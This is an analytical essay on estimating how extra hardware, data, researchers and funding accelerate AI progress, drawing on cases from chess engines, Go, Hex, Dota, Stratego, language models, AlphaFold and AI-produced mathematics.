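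It's hard to tell how much each input contributed. DeepMind had roughly ten times as many people as Facebook and 26 times the training hardware, and both helped it find and test new methods. Nobody ran an experiment that would separate their effects, such as giving a two-person team DeepMind's processors for a year.

The component tests narrow down what was new. Without its value network, single-machine AlphaGo rated 2,416, which was 487 points above Crazy Stone. That lead came from combining tree search with a network that predicts moves, which Facebook and others were already doing. The value network added another 474 points, about half of the full single-machine version's lead over Crazy Stone.

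A programmer on the mailing list had already posted in early 2015 about training a network to predict who would win. But AlphaGo's success with the idea impressed other Go programmers, one of whom wrote that AlphaGo did what the field had failed to do for over 20 years. A forecaster who knew about DeepMind's staff and processors could have guessed that it would try something similar, but would have had no good way to predict the 474 points.

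## Estimating the gain from more hardware and data

Anyone with access to an existing program can estimate how much it would gain from more hardware or data before a rich sponsor takes up the problem. DeepMind published a study of how AlphaGo's strength varied with hardware, but only after the program had beaten a professional. The method is to run the program at several scales, doubling its hardware or data each time and changing nothing else. Performance is then fitted against the logarithm of scale, and the fit is extended to the largest amount a sponsor could plausibly supply. Dividing the extra performance by the yearly slope of the old trend converts it to years of progress.

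Chess is a good place to try this, because old programs and old speed benchmarks survive, and computers can play thousands of games overnight.

### Deep Blue and a desktop from 1994

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the machine had 30 general-purpose processors, each controlling 16 chips that could only play chess. It examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match. A version with 216 chess chips instead of 480 had lost to Kasparov the year before. The designers also changed how the machine judged positions. They thought the 1996 version already searched well enough, and they spent most of the time between the matches on this judgment.

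IBM could have had a machine more than a hundred times faster without better chips, if it had been willing to pay for one. Hsu (1999) pointed out in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that at least one computer of the same family had over 4,000 processors. A forecaster needs this sort of figure to know how far to extend the fit, and can find it by looking at what hardware is for sale.

In 2020 the LessWrong user hippke tested how much of the hardware in IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer better algorithms could have replaced. *Measuring hardware overhang* used 10,000 simulated matches between Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, and slowed-down copies of itself and older programs, then estimated which year's processors would have run at each speed. Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's level, about 2,850 Elo, at 68 million instructions a second. A 100 MHz Intel 486, released in 1994,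 ran about 70 million. With the right program, an ordinary desktop could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. Stockfish would have examined only a few thousand positions a second on that machine, while Deep Blue examined roughly 20,000 times as many.

By hippke's estimate, the overhang relative to the desktop programs of the time was slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude. The estimates of processor speed could be off by 20% or even 50%, but that error is small compared with a factor of several hundred. A more serious problem is that hippke gave every simulated machine the same amount of memory, which may be unrealistic for the oldest ones. The gap also shrinks on machines from the 1980s, which were too slow to do much with any algorithm.

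Exploiting this overhang required a better algorithm, so nobody in 1994 could have done it by buying processors. To find out how much a sponsor's money would improve performance, one has to reverse the test and run an old program on new hardware.

### An old program on new hardware

Paul Christiano asked for that test, and hippke reported the results in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). The first attempt used Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, which lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish 14. The gap was clearly huge, but its size can't be estimated from that result.

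So hippke switched to two more closely matched opponents, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Over those eight years, a good desktop processor became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. The old version gained 189 Elo when given eight times the computation, but it needed 32 times the original computation to match the new version. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and hippke expected but didn't show that longer games would give similar results.

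The Stockfish team's tests measured a gap of 631 Elo between the two versions, while an independent rating list that compares many programs showed a gap of 379. hippke divided the 189 Elo attributed to hardware by each figure and concluded that hardware explains 30 to 50% of progress in computer chess and algorithms explain the rest.

This probably overstates hardware's share. The team's 631 points are the gap between two versions running at equal speed, so they reflect algorithms alone. Total progress would be 631 plus the 189 points from hardware, and hardware's share would be 23%. If the independent list also compared the versions on equal machines, the same calculation with its figure gives 33%.

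The earlier test suggests that hardware supplied a larger share of the progress, roughly 56%. Stockfish 8 rated about 3,400 on a 2019 computer and 2,850 on the 1994 one, so newer hardware added about 550 points. Rebel 6 rated 2,415 on a Pentium about as old as the 1994 computer, so better algorithms account for the remaining 435 or so points.

The two tests cover different years and use different rating lists, but their results would probably differ even without those problems. Some gains need both a modern program and a modern machine, and each test attributes them to whichever change comes second. The first test changes the algorithm first, on a slow machine, so everything the new program then gains from faster processors counts as a hardware gain. The reverse test changes the hardware first, and the old program can't make full use of it. The old program's gain, which is usually the smaller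 one, is the better estimate of what a sponsor could do with today's methods.

Studies of other problems have the same difficulty. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) compared programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true, running old ones on a 2019 computer and modern ones on a 1999 PC. The modern programs did slightly better. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes more of the improvement to hardware. It attributes at least half of all improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power, but that half includes the algorithm changes needed to use the extra power.

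### Shrinking gains per doubling

Over a wide range, the number of points a chess program gains from each doubling varies, although a straight-line fit assumes it is constant. In one experiment, Houdini 3, a program from 2013, played against copies of itself that could examine half as many positions per move.

| Positions per move | Elo gained from the doubling |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
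| 4,000 to 8,000 | 280 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 156 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 134 |
| 1 million to 2 million | 93 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 |

Suppose somebody had tested Houdini only up to 16,000 positions. The average gain in those tests was 273 Elo per doubling, so a straight line predicts 2,187 more points from the next eight doublings. The real gain was 1,100. The three test results already show the gains shrinking by about 12% per doubling, and continuing that trend predicts 1,134 points. A fit to three noisy results won't usually be this accurate, but allowing for shrinking returns clearly gives a better prediction here.

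If the latest doubling added *g* points and each new one adds *r* times as much as the one before, then *n* more doublings add

g·r·(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Over Houdini's whole range, *r* is about 0.87. A sponsor with 64 times the hardware would have six more doublings, which would add about 300 Elo, compared with 474 if each doubling added 79. If this fit is right, even unlimited hardware would add only about 550 Elo.

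Ratings rose by about 40 Elo a year from Rebel 6's 2,415 in the mid-1990s to Stockfish 8's 3,400 in 2019. At that rate, the purchase is worth nearly eight years of progress if returns shrink, or twelve if they stay constant. Both figures are probably too high because Houdini was playing against itself. The Stockfish team's self-play tests exaggerated the gap between versions by two thirds compared with the independent list. A similar correction here would reduce the lower estimate to about 180 Elo, or less than five years. The estimates therefore range from about five to twelve years, depending on the curve and the choice of opponents.

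Measuring the speed-up directly is safer than inferring it from ratings. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts Stockfish's rating gains into equivalent speed-ups at a fixed rate of about 99 Elo per doubling. At that rate, Stockfish 13 was worth a 14-fold speed-up over Stockfish 3 based on the independent list, or 82-fold based on the team's own tests. When hippke instead gave the old version more time until it matched the new one, it needed 32 times as much.

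### Small tests and large results

The best evidence that small experiments can predict the results of large ones comes from Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's training method to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The training took about 500 GPU-hours, few enough for one person working alone.

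Strength followed the same curve on every board. It stayed flat until training passed a minimum, then rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in computation, and levelled off at perfect play. The curves from small boards predicted those on larger boards, and the error fell quickly as Jones added board sizes to the fit. Each extra row multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. A 9×9 board took just under three hours on one GPU, so an 11×11 board should take about six days if the rule still holds.

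Jones had wondered whether performance would spike when a network discovered some key insight, but he found no spikes. He warned that this might be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, which are also simple board games with nothing hidden from the players.

Jones also found that with ten times as much computation in training, a program could need about 15 times less during play to play equally well. A test that varies only thinking time, like the chess experiments above, can therefore leave out much of the improvement a sponsor could buy.

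Dota 2 is a much harder game. Two teams of five control heroes on a large map, most of which they can't see, and a match takes around 45 minutes. Researchers generally believed learning over such long periods would need new methods. OpenAI (2018) instead ran Proximal Policy Optimization, an existing trial-and-error learning algorithm, on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores. The resulting program, OpenAI Five, began beating amateur teams "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations". In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, although only 17 of the game's 117 heroes were available.

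Between August 2018 and that match, the team had little more hardware to add, so they trained the program for longer. It went from about 10,000 years of games against itself to 45,000, and OpenAI reports that the final version beat the August one 99.9% of the time. The team also kept changing the program during those months, so the improvement can't all be due to extra training.

For OpenAI Five, a scaling study would have been better than expert opinion. OpenAI had used a smaller version of the same system for one-against-one Dota the year before, and running it at several scales would at least have given a hint that the known algorithm could still improve.

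The total computation used in a project is a poor guide to how much hardware the result required. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second program from scratch once the code and settings were final. It used about 20% as much computation as the original and won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten the world champions. Most of the original computation had gone into training a program that was still under development.

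### A small budget that beat a large one

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an enemy piece is only when it fights one of their own. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that reached the top three on an internet platform. The project involved dozens of researchers and millions of dollars' worth of computation, but top human players remained better.

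*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program trained for a few thousand dollars. The main training run took one week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Ataraxos won 15, drew four and lost one of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more Stratego titles than anyone else.

Ataraxos used about 1/500th of DeepNash's computing budget for this training. Better learning cut the number of practice games by a factor of about 30, and newer processors and a very fast simulator cut the cost of each game by a factor of about 17. Ataraxos also searched ahead during play, which DeepNash's designers had practically given up on because Stratego hides so much information from players.

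A forecaster in 2022 who extended a scaling curve for DeepNash would have estimated that superhuman play would cost millions of dollars or more. It turned out to cost a few thousand. The curve would have been a reasonable guide to what DeepMind could achieve by spending more on its existing method, but not to the least that anyone else would need to spend.

Generals.io, an online strategy game, is a similar case to Stratego. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) reached superhuman play after seven days on four GPUs. Their program beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Both projects had simulators that could play millions of moves a second, so it is worth checking how fast a simulator for a game of this kind could run before assuming that only a large company can afford to try.

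### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

The estimates so far add hardware and algorithms as separate terms, which assumes that a better algorithm helps a small project as much as a large one. For language models, this assumption seems to be badly wrong.

According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the sources of this gain. They removed modern improvements, such as better optimizers, from a small model one at a time. All the changes they tested, plus generous allowances for those they didn't, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency.

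They then compared two designs at several scales. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, and the Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind today's language models. A modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, and when the researchers extrapolated to the computation behind a typical notable model of 2023, they estimated a total gain from all algorithms of about 3,360-fold. At very small scales the gain was only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that a decade of better chips would bring.

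The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The figure of 3,360 is a long extrapolation from experiments in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), a tiny fraction of the number in the models companies train. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more careful tuning of the LSTMs might shrink the difference.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme model to show what can follow. The usual assumption is that capability is C = A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training computation. Suppose instead that algorithms help only while there is enough computation to exploit them, so that

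C = T × min(A, T)

If T is 100 and A is 1,000, capability is 100 × 100, or 10,000, and further work on algorithms adds nothing. If a sponsor then provides ten times as much computation, capability becomes 1,000 × 1,000, or 1,000,000. Under the simple product, the rise would be tenfold. Here it is a hundredfold, because the extra computation also brings existing algorithms into use. If computation stops growing, progress in this model eventually stops too, even if researchers keep improving the algorithms.

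Real language models lie somewhere between these two formulas. The paper also offers a less gloomy explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected to keep scaling up. If their hardware were fixed, they might look for algorithms that do more with it.

A forecaster should therefore test the newest methods at more than one scale and see whether their advantage grows. Multiplying the gains from separate improvements is also a poor way to estimate their combined effect. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the individual gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave a factor of only 7.9.

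The gain also depends on who buys the hardware. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the frontier advanced mainly because training computation grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared algorithms reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.5. But developers differed by as much as 61-fold in the computation they needed to reach the same capability. A newcomer with a huge cluster but mediocre methods could therefore lose much of its hardware advantage.

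### When money can buy data

Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data could account for most of the apparent gains in software. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tested this idea by combining model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest scale they tried, newer data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

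They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a design effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. Fully independent gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold, but their figure for both changes together, 1.57-fold a year, comes to only about 15-fold over six years, so these gains overlap too. Their models were also very small, and they suspect that selecting data carefully matters less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text.

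The test for data resembles the one for hardware. A forecaster can train the system on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the existing data, and measure how much the last doubling added. It is harder to find out whether a sponsor could get the next doubling. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) separates three needs that can be met with money to different degrees: more data of the same kind, better examples of the same skills, and examples of missing skills.

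In games, more data of the same kind is easy to get because a program can play itself as often as the processors allow. The hardware estimate already covers this data, as with AlphaGo's self-play games. But the program needs a steady supply of new games. Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of Dota experience two or three times halved the speed of learning, and that using it eight times might prevent the program from learning to play competently. A sponsor who bought processors for learning without enough machines to play the games would have wasted much of the money.

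Companies can buy better examples from people who have the skill. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from, and startups turn existing software into practice tasks with automatic checks. This works as long as the experts are better than the system. Once the system surpasses them, developers have to create better examples than any human has produced. Forethought expects this to be slower but not impossible, because setting and checking a hard problem is often easier than solving it.

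Public text is harder to expand. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are different selections from the same crawl of the web, and selecting more carefully can only help so much. They didn't test whether text written by AI can make up for the limited supply. Data for missing skills can be the slowest to collect if the examples come from the physical world. For instance, a company can buy more sensors for a factory machine that breaks down once a year, but it will still record only one breakdown a year.

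### Signs that an extrapolation will fail

The most common warning sign is an extrapolation that covers a wider range than the data behind it. The straight line for Houdini was fitted to three doublings and used to predict eight. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used small language models to work out how to divide computation between a larger network and more data. They recommended too little data, partly because their models were so small. The mistake made little difference within the range they had tested, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for a typical notable model of 2023, correcting it was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much computation. When the fitted range is short, it helps to leave out the largest test, predict its result from the smaller ones and measure the error.

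A test can also be too small to show any gain. Below a minimum amount of training, Jones's Hex players were no better than random, and that minimum rose fourfold with each extra row on the board. Someone who tested only below the minimum would have concluded that more hardware was useless. If a system performs at chance and doubling its resources changes nothing, the test can't be used to estimate how much a large sponsor would gain.

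Saturation is easier to spot because each doubling adds less than the one before, as with Houdini. The engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) was rated 1,658 without any search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 Elo. A version with a smaller network gained 176 Elo from the same increase. The limit therefore depends partly on the program, and a forecaster should check whether a different program still has room to improve. In Hex, by contrast, the limit is perfect play, which more investment cannot raise.

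Finally, the method may not suit the available hardware. When hippke tried Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, on simulated old machines without GPUs, it needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo. Some old computers might not have had enough memory to run the network. Processors that can't run the best method shouldn't count towards the overhang.

Even when processors are suitable, adding more doesn't always speed up training in proportion. In Berner and colleagues' experiments, eight times the hardware made early training only about 2.5 times faster, so reaching the same level took about three times as much processor time. They suspected that the extra machines would help more later in training, when the problem gets harder. Without evidence of such a benefit, a forecaster should base the estimate on the speed-up the system has achieved on many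 processors rather than the number of processors the sponsor can buy.

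## Estimating the gain from more researchers and money

Forecasters can measure how much a program improves when they double its hardware. They can't rerun a research project with twice the staff, so they have to estimate the effect of extra researchers from fields where effort grew and someone recorded the results.

### Counting effort

Even with good records, the measured growth in research effort depends heavily on what is counted. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured the research behind Moore's Law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. They added up research spending by about 40 makers of chips and chip-making equipment, then divided it by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. By their main measure, effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chips kept improving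 by about 35% a year.

With a narrower definition of chip research, effort grew only 8-fold, and with a broader one it grew 26-fold. Intel's own effort grew 347-fold, because the company accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Someone who tracks only today's leading AI company could overestimate the growth in the field's effort in the same way.

Dividing by wages matters when a rich company enters a field and bids up salaries. If it spends ten times as much as the previous leader but pays its researchers twice as much for the same ability, it gets five times the effort. Spending has one advantage over headcount as a measure of effort, which is that less able researchers usually earn less and so add less to the total.

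### The idea-production equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that goes back to work by Charles Jones in the 1990s:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of the best algorithms, S is research effort, and α is a constant. The power λ (lambda) is usually below one because researchers duplicate one another's work, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". The power β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves.

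Many growth models set λ to one and β to zero, so a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at the same rate forever. Bloom and colleagues found that this doesn't fit the history of chips, where 18 times the effort produced the same rate of growth. They found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields and for treatments of cancer and heart disease.

If effort rises tenfold, the pace of progress at first rises by a factor of 10^λ, which is 3.2 if λ is 0.5 and 5.6 if λ is 0.75.

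Economists don't agree on the value of λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 and cites evidence that λ is above 0.5. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates from 0.10 to 0.85, so the same tenfold increase could make progress 1.3 to 7 times as fast. A meta-analysis cited in *Estimating Idea Production* found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 for simplicity and check their results with 0.75.

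They also suggest that duplication is worse when effort doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. Since a rich newcomer usually arrives suddenly, a forecaster should lean towards the lower values. But some apparent duplication may be a decline in talent, because the most able people tend to enter research first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that this decline accounts for about half of the effect. A company that can hire the best people in a field may avoid the decline for a while.

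According to the same work, to fit 100 years of technological progress into ten, with λ at 0.75, the world would need about 21.5 times the research effort to start progressing ten times faster. Because ideas would keep getting harder to find, it would need roughly 620 times the original effort by the end of the decade.

### From a faster pace to a lead in years

New processors can improve a program as soon as they are running, but the gain from new researchers builds up gradually, because they increase the rate of progress. That gain over the old trend also levels off, because a larger group uses up the easier ideas sooner.

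The size of the eventual lead depends on the ratio λ/β, the overall return to research, which is easier to estimate than λ alone. When effort and technology have both grown steadily for years, the return is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses a return of 1.25, based on studies of software in fields such as computer vision and chess. For language models, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates a return of about one, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

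Suppose that algorithms in some field double in efficiency every year while research effort doubles every 15 months, which gives a return of 1.25. A sponsor then multiplies the field's effort by ten and keeps it growing at the usual rate from there. After *t* years, the lead over the old trend is

lead in years = ln[10^λ − (10^λ − 1)·e^(−βgt)] / (βg)

where g is 0.69, the yearly growth rate of algorithms in logarithms, and β is λ/1.25.

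| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace at first, compared with the old pace | 3.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Lead after 1 year | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| Lead after 2 years | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |
| Lead after 4 years | 3.2 years | 3.7 years |
| Eventual lead | 4.2 years | 4.2 years |

The eventual lead is the same in both columns because it equals the time the field would have taken to increase its effort tenfold at its usual rate. More duplicated work delays the lead but doesn't reduce it. If the sponsor leaves after two years and effort drops back to its old path, the lead starts to shrink, and the funding will only have brought forward progress that would have happened later.

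These are years of algorithmic progress. If algorithms account for only half of the yearly improvement in performance, a four-year lead in algorithms puts results two years ahead. The calculation also assumes that the sponsor multiplies the effort of the whole field. A company whose team is ten times the size of any rival's may only double the field's total effort, and it already benefits from much of what its rivals publish.

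### Separating effort from time

Effort and technology usually grow together, so it's hard to tell whether the effort caused the progress. The same problem arises in manufacturing, where the cost of a product tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative output doubles, a pattern called an experience curve. Large government orders might therefore make a technology cheaper, but the pattern could also arise because lower prices lead people to buy more, or because advances elsewhere reduce costs. When output grows exponentially, the logarithm of cumulative output rises almost linearly with time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of production from that of time.

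In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used American arms production in the Second World War as a natural experiment. The army ordered weapons because it needed them at the front, largely regardless of how their costs were changing. Production also rose steeply and then fell, so cumulative output didn't grow steadily over time. Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the hours of labour per car kept falling.

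They used three datasets to estimate how much of the change in cost was associated with growth in cumulative output and how much with the passage of time.

| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative output | Share of cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for ships, aircraft and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of more than 500 products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices for broad types of equipment | 7% | 54% |

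Lafond and colleagues conclude that production experience and time mattered about equally. The evidence from contract prices is weaker, because the effect of experience disappears when each type of equipment can have its own time trend. Products also varied widely, so a forecaster needs the particular product's history as well as the average.

An analyst who ignores time can overestimate how much unit costs fall as cumulative output grows. In these data, the estimated cost reduction from an eightfold rise in cumulative output is 18% without a time trend and 11% with one. For the same reason, someone who credits all past progress in an AI field to the researchers working on it will overestimate the effect of hiring more of them.

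The factories are only partly comparable to research because they mostly produced fixed designs. Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly data on research spending, so "experience" may include the effects of research as well as practice on the factory floor. It may also include the effects of better equipment, which accounted for most of the apparent learning in a study they cite of wartime cargo ships. But their method is useful for AI too. Changes in effort are most informative when they have little to do with how a field was progressing, for example when a company takes up a problem because its founder has always wanted to solve it.

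### Protein structure prediction before and after AlphaFold

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes. Biologists spent decades trying to predict the shape from the sequence, and they have unusually good records of their progress. Every two years since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have tried to predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100. Random predictions get about 20, a roughly correct overall shape gets about 50, and scores above 90 mean that nearly all the details are right.

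Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed in 2018, wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that the best scores for proteins unlike any with a known structure had barely changed for about ten years before CASP10 in 2012. They began to rise at CASP11 and rose substantially at CASP12, when academic groups learned to use evolutionary evidence. If two amino acids tend to change together across related proteins, they probably touch in the folded shape. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) reports that the precision of predicted contacts stayed at around 20% for many years. It then reached 47% at CASP12 and 70% at CASP13, as groups adopted deep neural networks for the later round.

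DeepMind entered for the first time at CASP13 and won with AlphaFold. AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold's progress was about 1.8 times the average gain per contest from CASP10 to CASP12. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's academic group, improved by almost exactly that average.

At two years per contest, AlphaFold was 1.6 years ahead of the recent trend. AlQuraishi warned against taking the figure too seriously because he had drawn the trend from only three contests. If he had included the flat decade, the trend would have been much lower and the jump much larger. Academic groups had also raised the best score by about as much between CASP11 and CASP12, without DeepMind.

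A forecast based on headcount would have badly underestimated this result. DeepMind had about ten researchers on the problem, while academic groups probably had a few hundred. Adding ten people to 200 increases effort by 5%, which would speed up progress by only 5% even if no work were duplicated.

AlQuraishi blamed the way academics worked. Groups kept their discoveries secret until each contest ended, so they repeated one another's work for two years at a time. Jinbo Xu's group had learned to predict the distances between amino acids, while Zhang's had better software for turning predictions into a shape. AlQuraishi thought a combination of the two might have rivalled AlphaFold, but nobody built it. University groups also had almost no professional software engineers. A forecaster should therefore ask how much of a field's existing effort is duplicated, because a small team that shares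 everything internally can add far more progress than you would expect from its size.

AlQuraishi estimated that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from simple new ideas and half from sophisticated engineering of the neural network. The main idea was to predict a range of likely distances for each pair of amino acids, then use those ranges directly to find the best shape. Money probably helped with the ideas as well. DeepMind's team tried and discarded many designs that were more complicated before finding this one, and AlQuraishi doubted that a team with fewer people and less computing power would have found it.

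He also thought people might be too optimistic about future progress, since "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once". Better engineering might raise the score at one contest without raising it further at the next. If the new trend continued anyway, he expected typical scores of around 85 in about four years.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 at CASP14 in 2020, two years after the first AlphaFold competed. It made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, whereas the first AlphaFold had led on a third. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi wrote that he hadn't expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s, though he had never published that forecast. On moderately difficult proteins, other teams' best predictions typically scored 75 and AlphaFold 2's around 90, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving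 Protein Structures* (2020).

AlQuraishi's warning was still partly right. John Jumper, who led the project, told *Nature* that the team had tried to build on the first AlphaFold but eventually stopped making progress. So the gain from applying better engineering to the field's existing approach seems to have run out. The larger gain came from a different method. AlphaFold 2 uses the sequences of related proteins directly, instead of a statistical summary of them, and its designers trained the whole system together to produce the final shape.

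A 2018 forecast that treated DeepMind's entry as a one-off jump would have been far too low for 2020, and one that extended the new, steeper trend would have been closer but still too low. Forecasters needed to account for DeepMind staying in the field with a strong team and plenty of computing power. It trained AlphaFold 2 on about 128 of Google's AI chips for several weeks, a lot by academic standards. When a sponsor plans to stay, the forecast should include some chance that its team finds a new method, even though nobody can say in advance what the method will be.

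Other groups' results can help estimate what would have happened without the newcomer. AlQuraishi judged that the next-best group at CASP14 did about as well as his 2018 forecast implied. But DeepMind had explained its first method in enough detail for others to copy it, so this group's progress probably came partly from DeepMind's work.

### AI systems as a new supply of effort

Companies can now add research effort without hiring anyone, by running thousands of copies of an AI system at once for as long as they have enough processors. The clearest example so far is in mathematics.

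On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). It withdrew the three because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

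Some of these problems may have stayed open mainly because few people had worked on them, so solving them may not be a reliable measure of how good the model is at mathematics. Mathematicians have limited time, and many questions at the end of a paper get little attention. A model no better than a competent specialist could solve some of them just by being the first to work seriously on each for a day.

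Earlier neglect of a problem can't explain the best results. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) notes that mathematicians had studied the problem for nearly 80 years and quotes a book's description of it as possibly the best known in its field.

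In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten problems of substantial interest to specialists. There had been no progress on the main result for any of them for at least a decade. The specialists' interest makes neglect a less likely explanation for the earlier lack of progress than it would be for an obscure question, though a decade without progress can also mean that most people had given up.

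Effort of this kind is cheap. OpenAI put the cost of finding the ten August solutions at roughly $2,000, apparently in total. Willison (2026) took the figure to be per problem and noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. If each attempt in October cost the same as a successful one in August, trying 4,000 problems would have cost $800,000 on the first reading and up to $8 million on Willison's. A large company could afford either, so money alone doesn't explain why nobody had done this earlier. Earlier models couldn't have made a search on this scale worthwhile.

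The 372 results therefore depended on both a capable model and a large number of attempts. How much credit each gets depends on which is added first, as with AlphaGo's neural networks and the processors that ran them. The best test would be to give an older model the same 4,000 problems and the same prompts. If it made progress on, say, 120 of the 372, trying the problems would have been enough for those 120, and the other 252 would have needed the stronger model. In August, Zvi wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that it was unclear how far Astra, the model behind the ten results, surpassed earlier models in mathematics.

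Sorting the problems by how much attention they had received would also help. If the success rate was 20% for problems that only one or two papers mention and 2% for well-known ones, most of the gain came from trying neglected problems. If the rates were similar, the model's ability mattered more.

Work on neglected problems can produce a surge of results that doesn't repeat. A second search of the same list would start with the 3,600 or so problems the model had already failed to solve, so running it again would bring diminishing returns. Ten attempts would solve far fewer than the 62% of problems expected if every attempt had an independent 9.3% chance of success, because some problems are far harder than others and copies of one model tend to fail in similar ways. Spreading AI systems across different problems avoids the duplication that comes from putting many copies on the same one.

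### When researchers have to wait for experiments

Mathematics suits this new supply of effort because a proof doesn't need a laboratory, but people may still have to read the results. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the October papers came with proof code that a computer can check, leaving around 400 without it.

Most AI research also needs processors for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the other 90% for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Adding researchers may not help much if they don't have the computing power to test more ideas.

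A company's budget gives a rough idea of the limit. If the company divides its money sensibly, a 1% increase in one input should raise its total research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. The same paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. At that share, ten times as many researchers with the same processors would produce about 2.2 times the research effort (10^(1/3)).

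This assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for a lack of experiments. If they are poor substitutes, a better formula is

effort = 1 / (s/L + (1 − s)/E)

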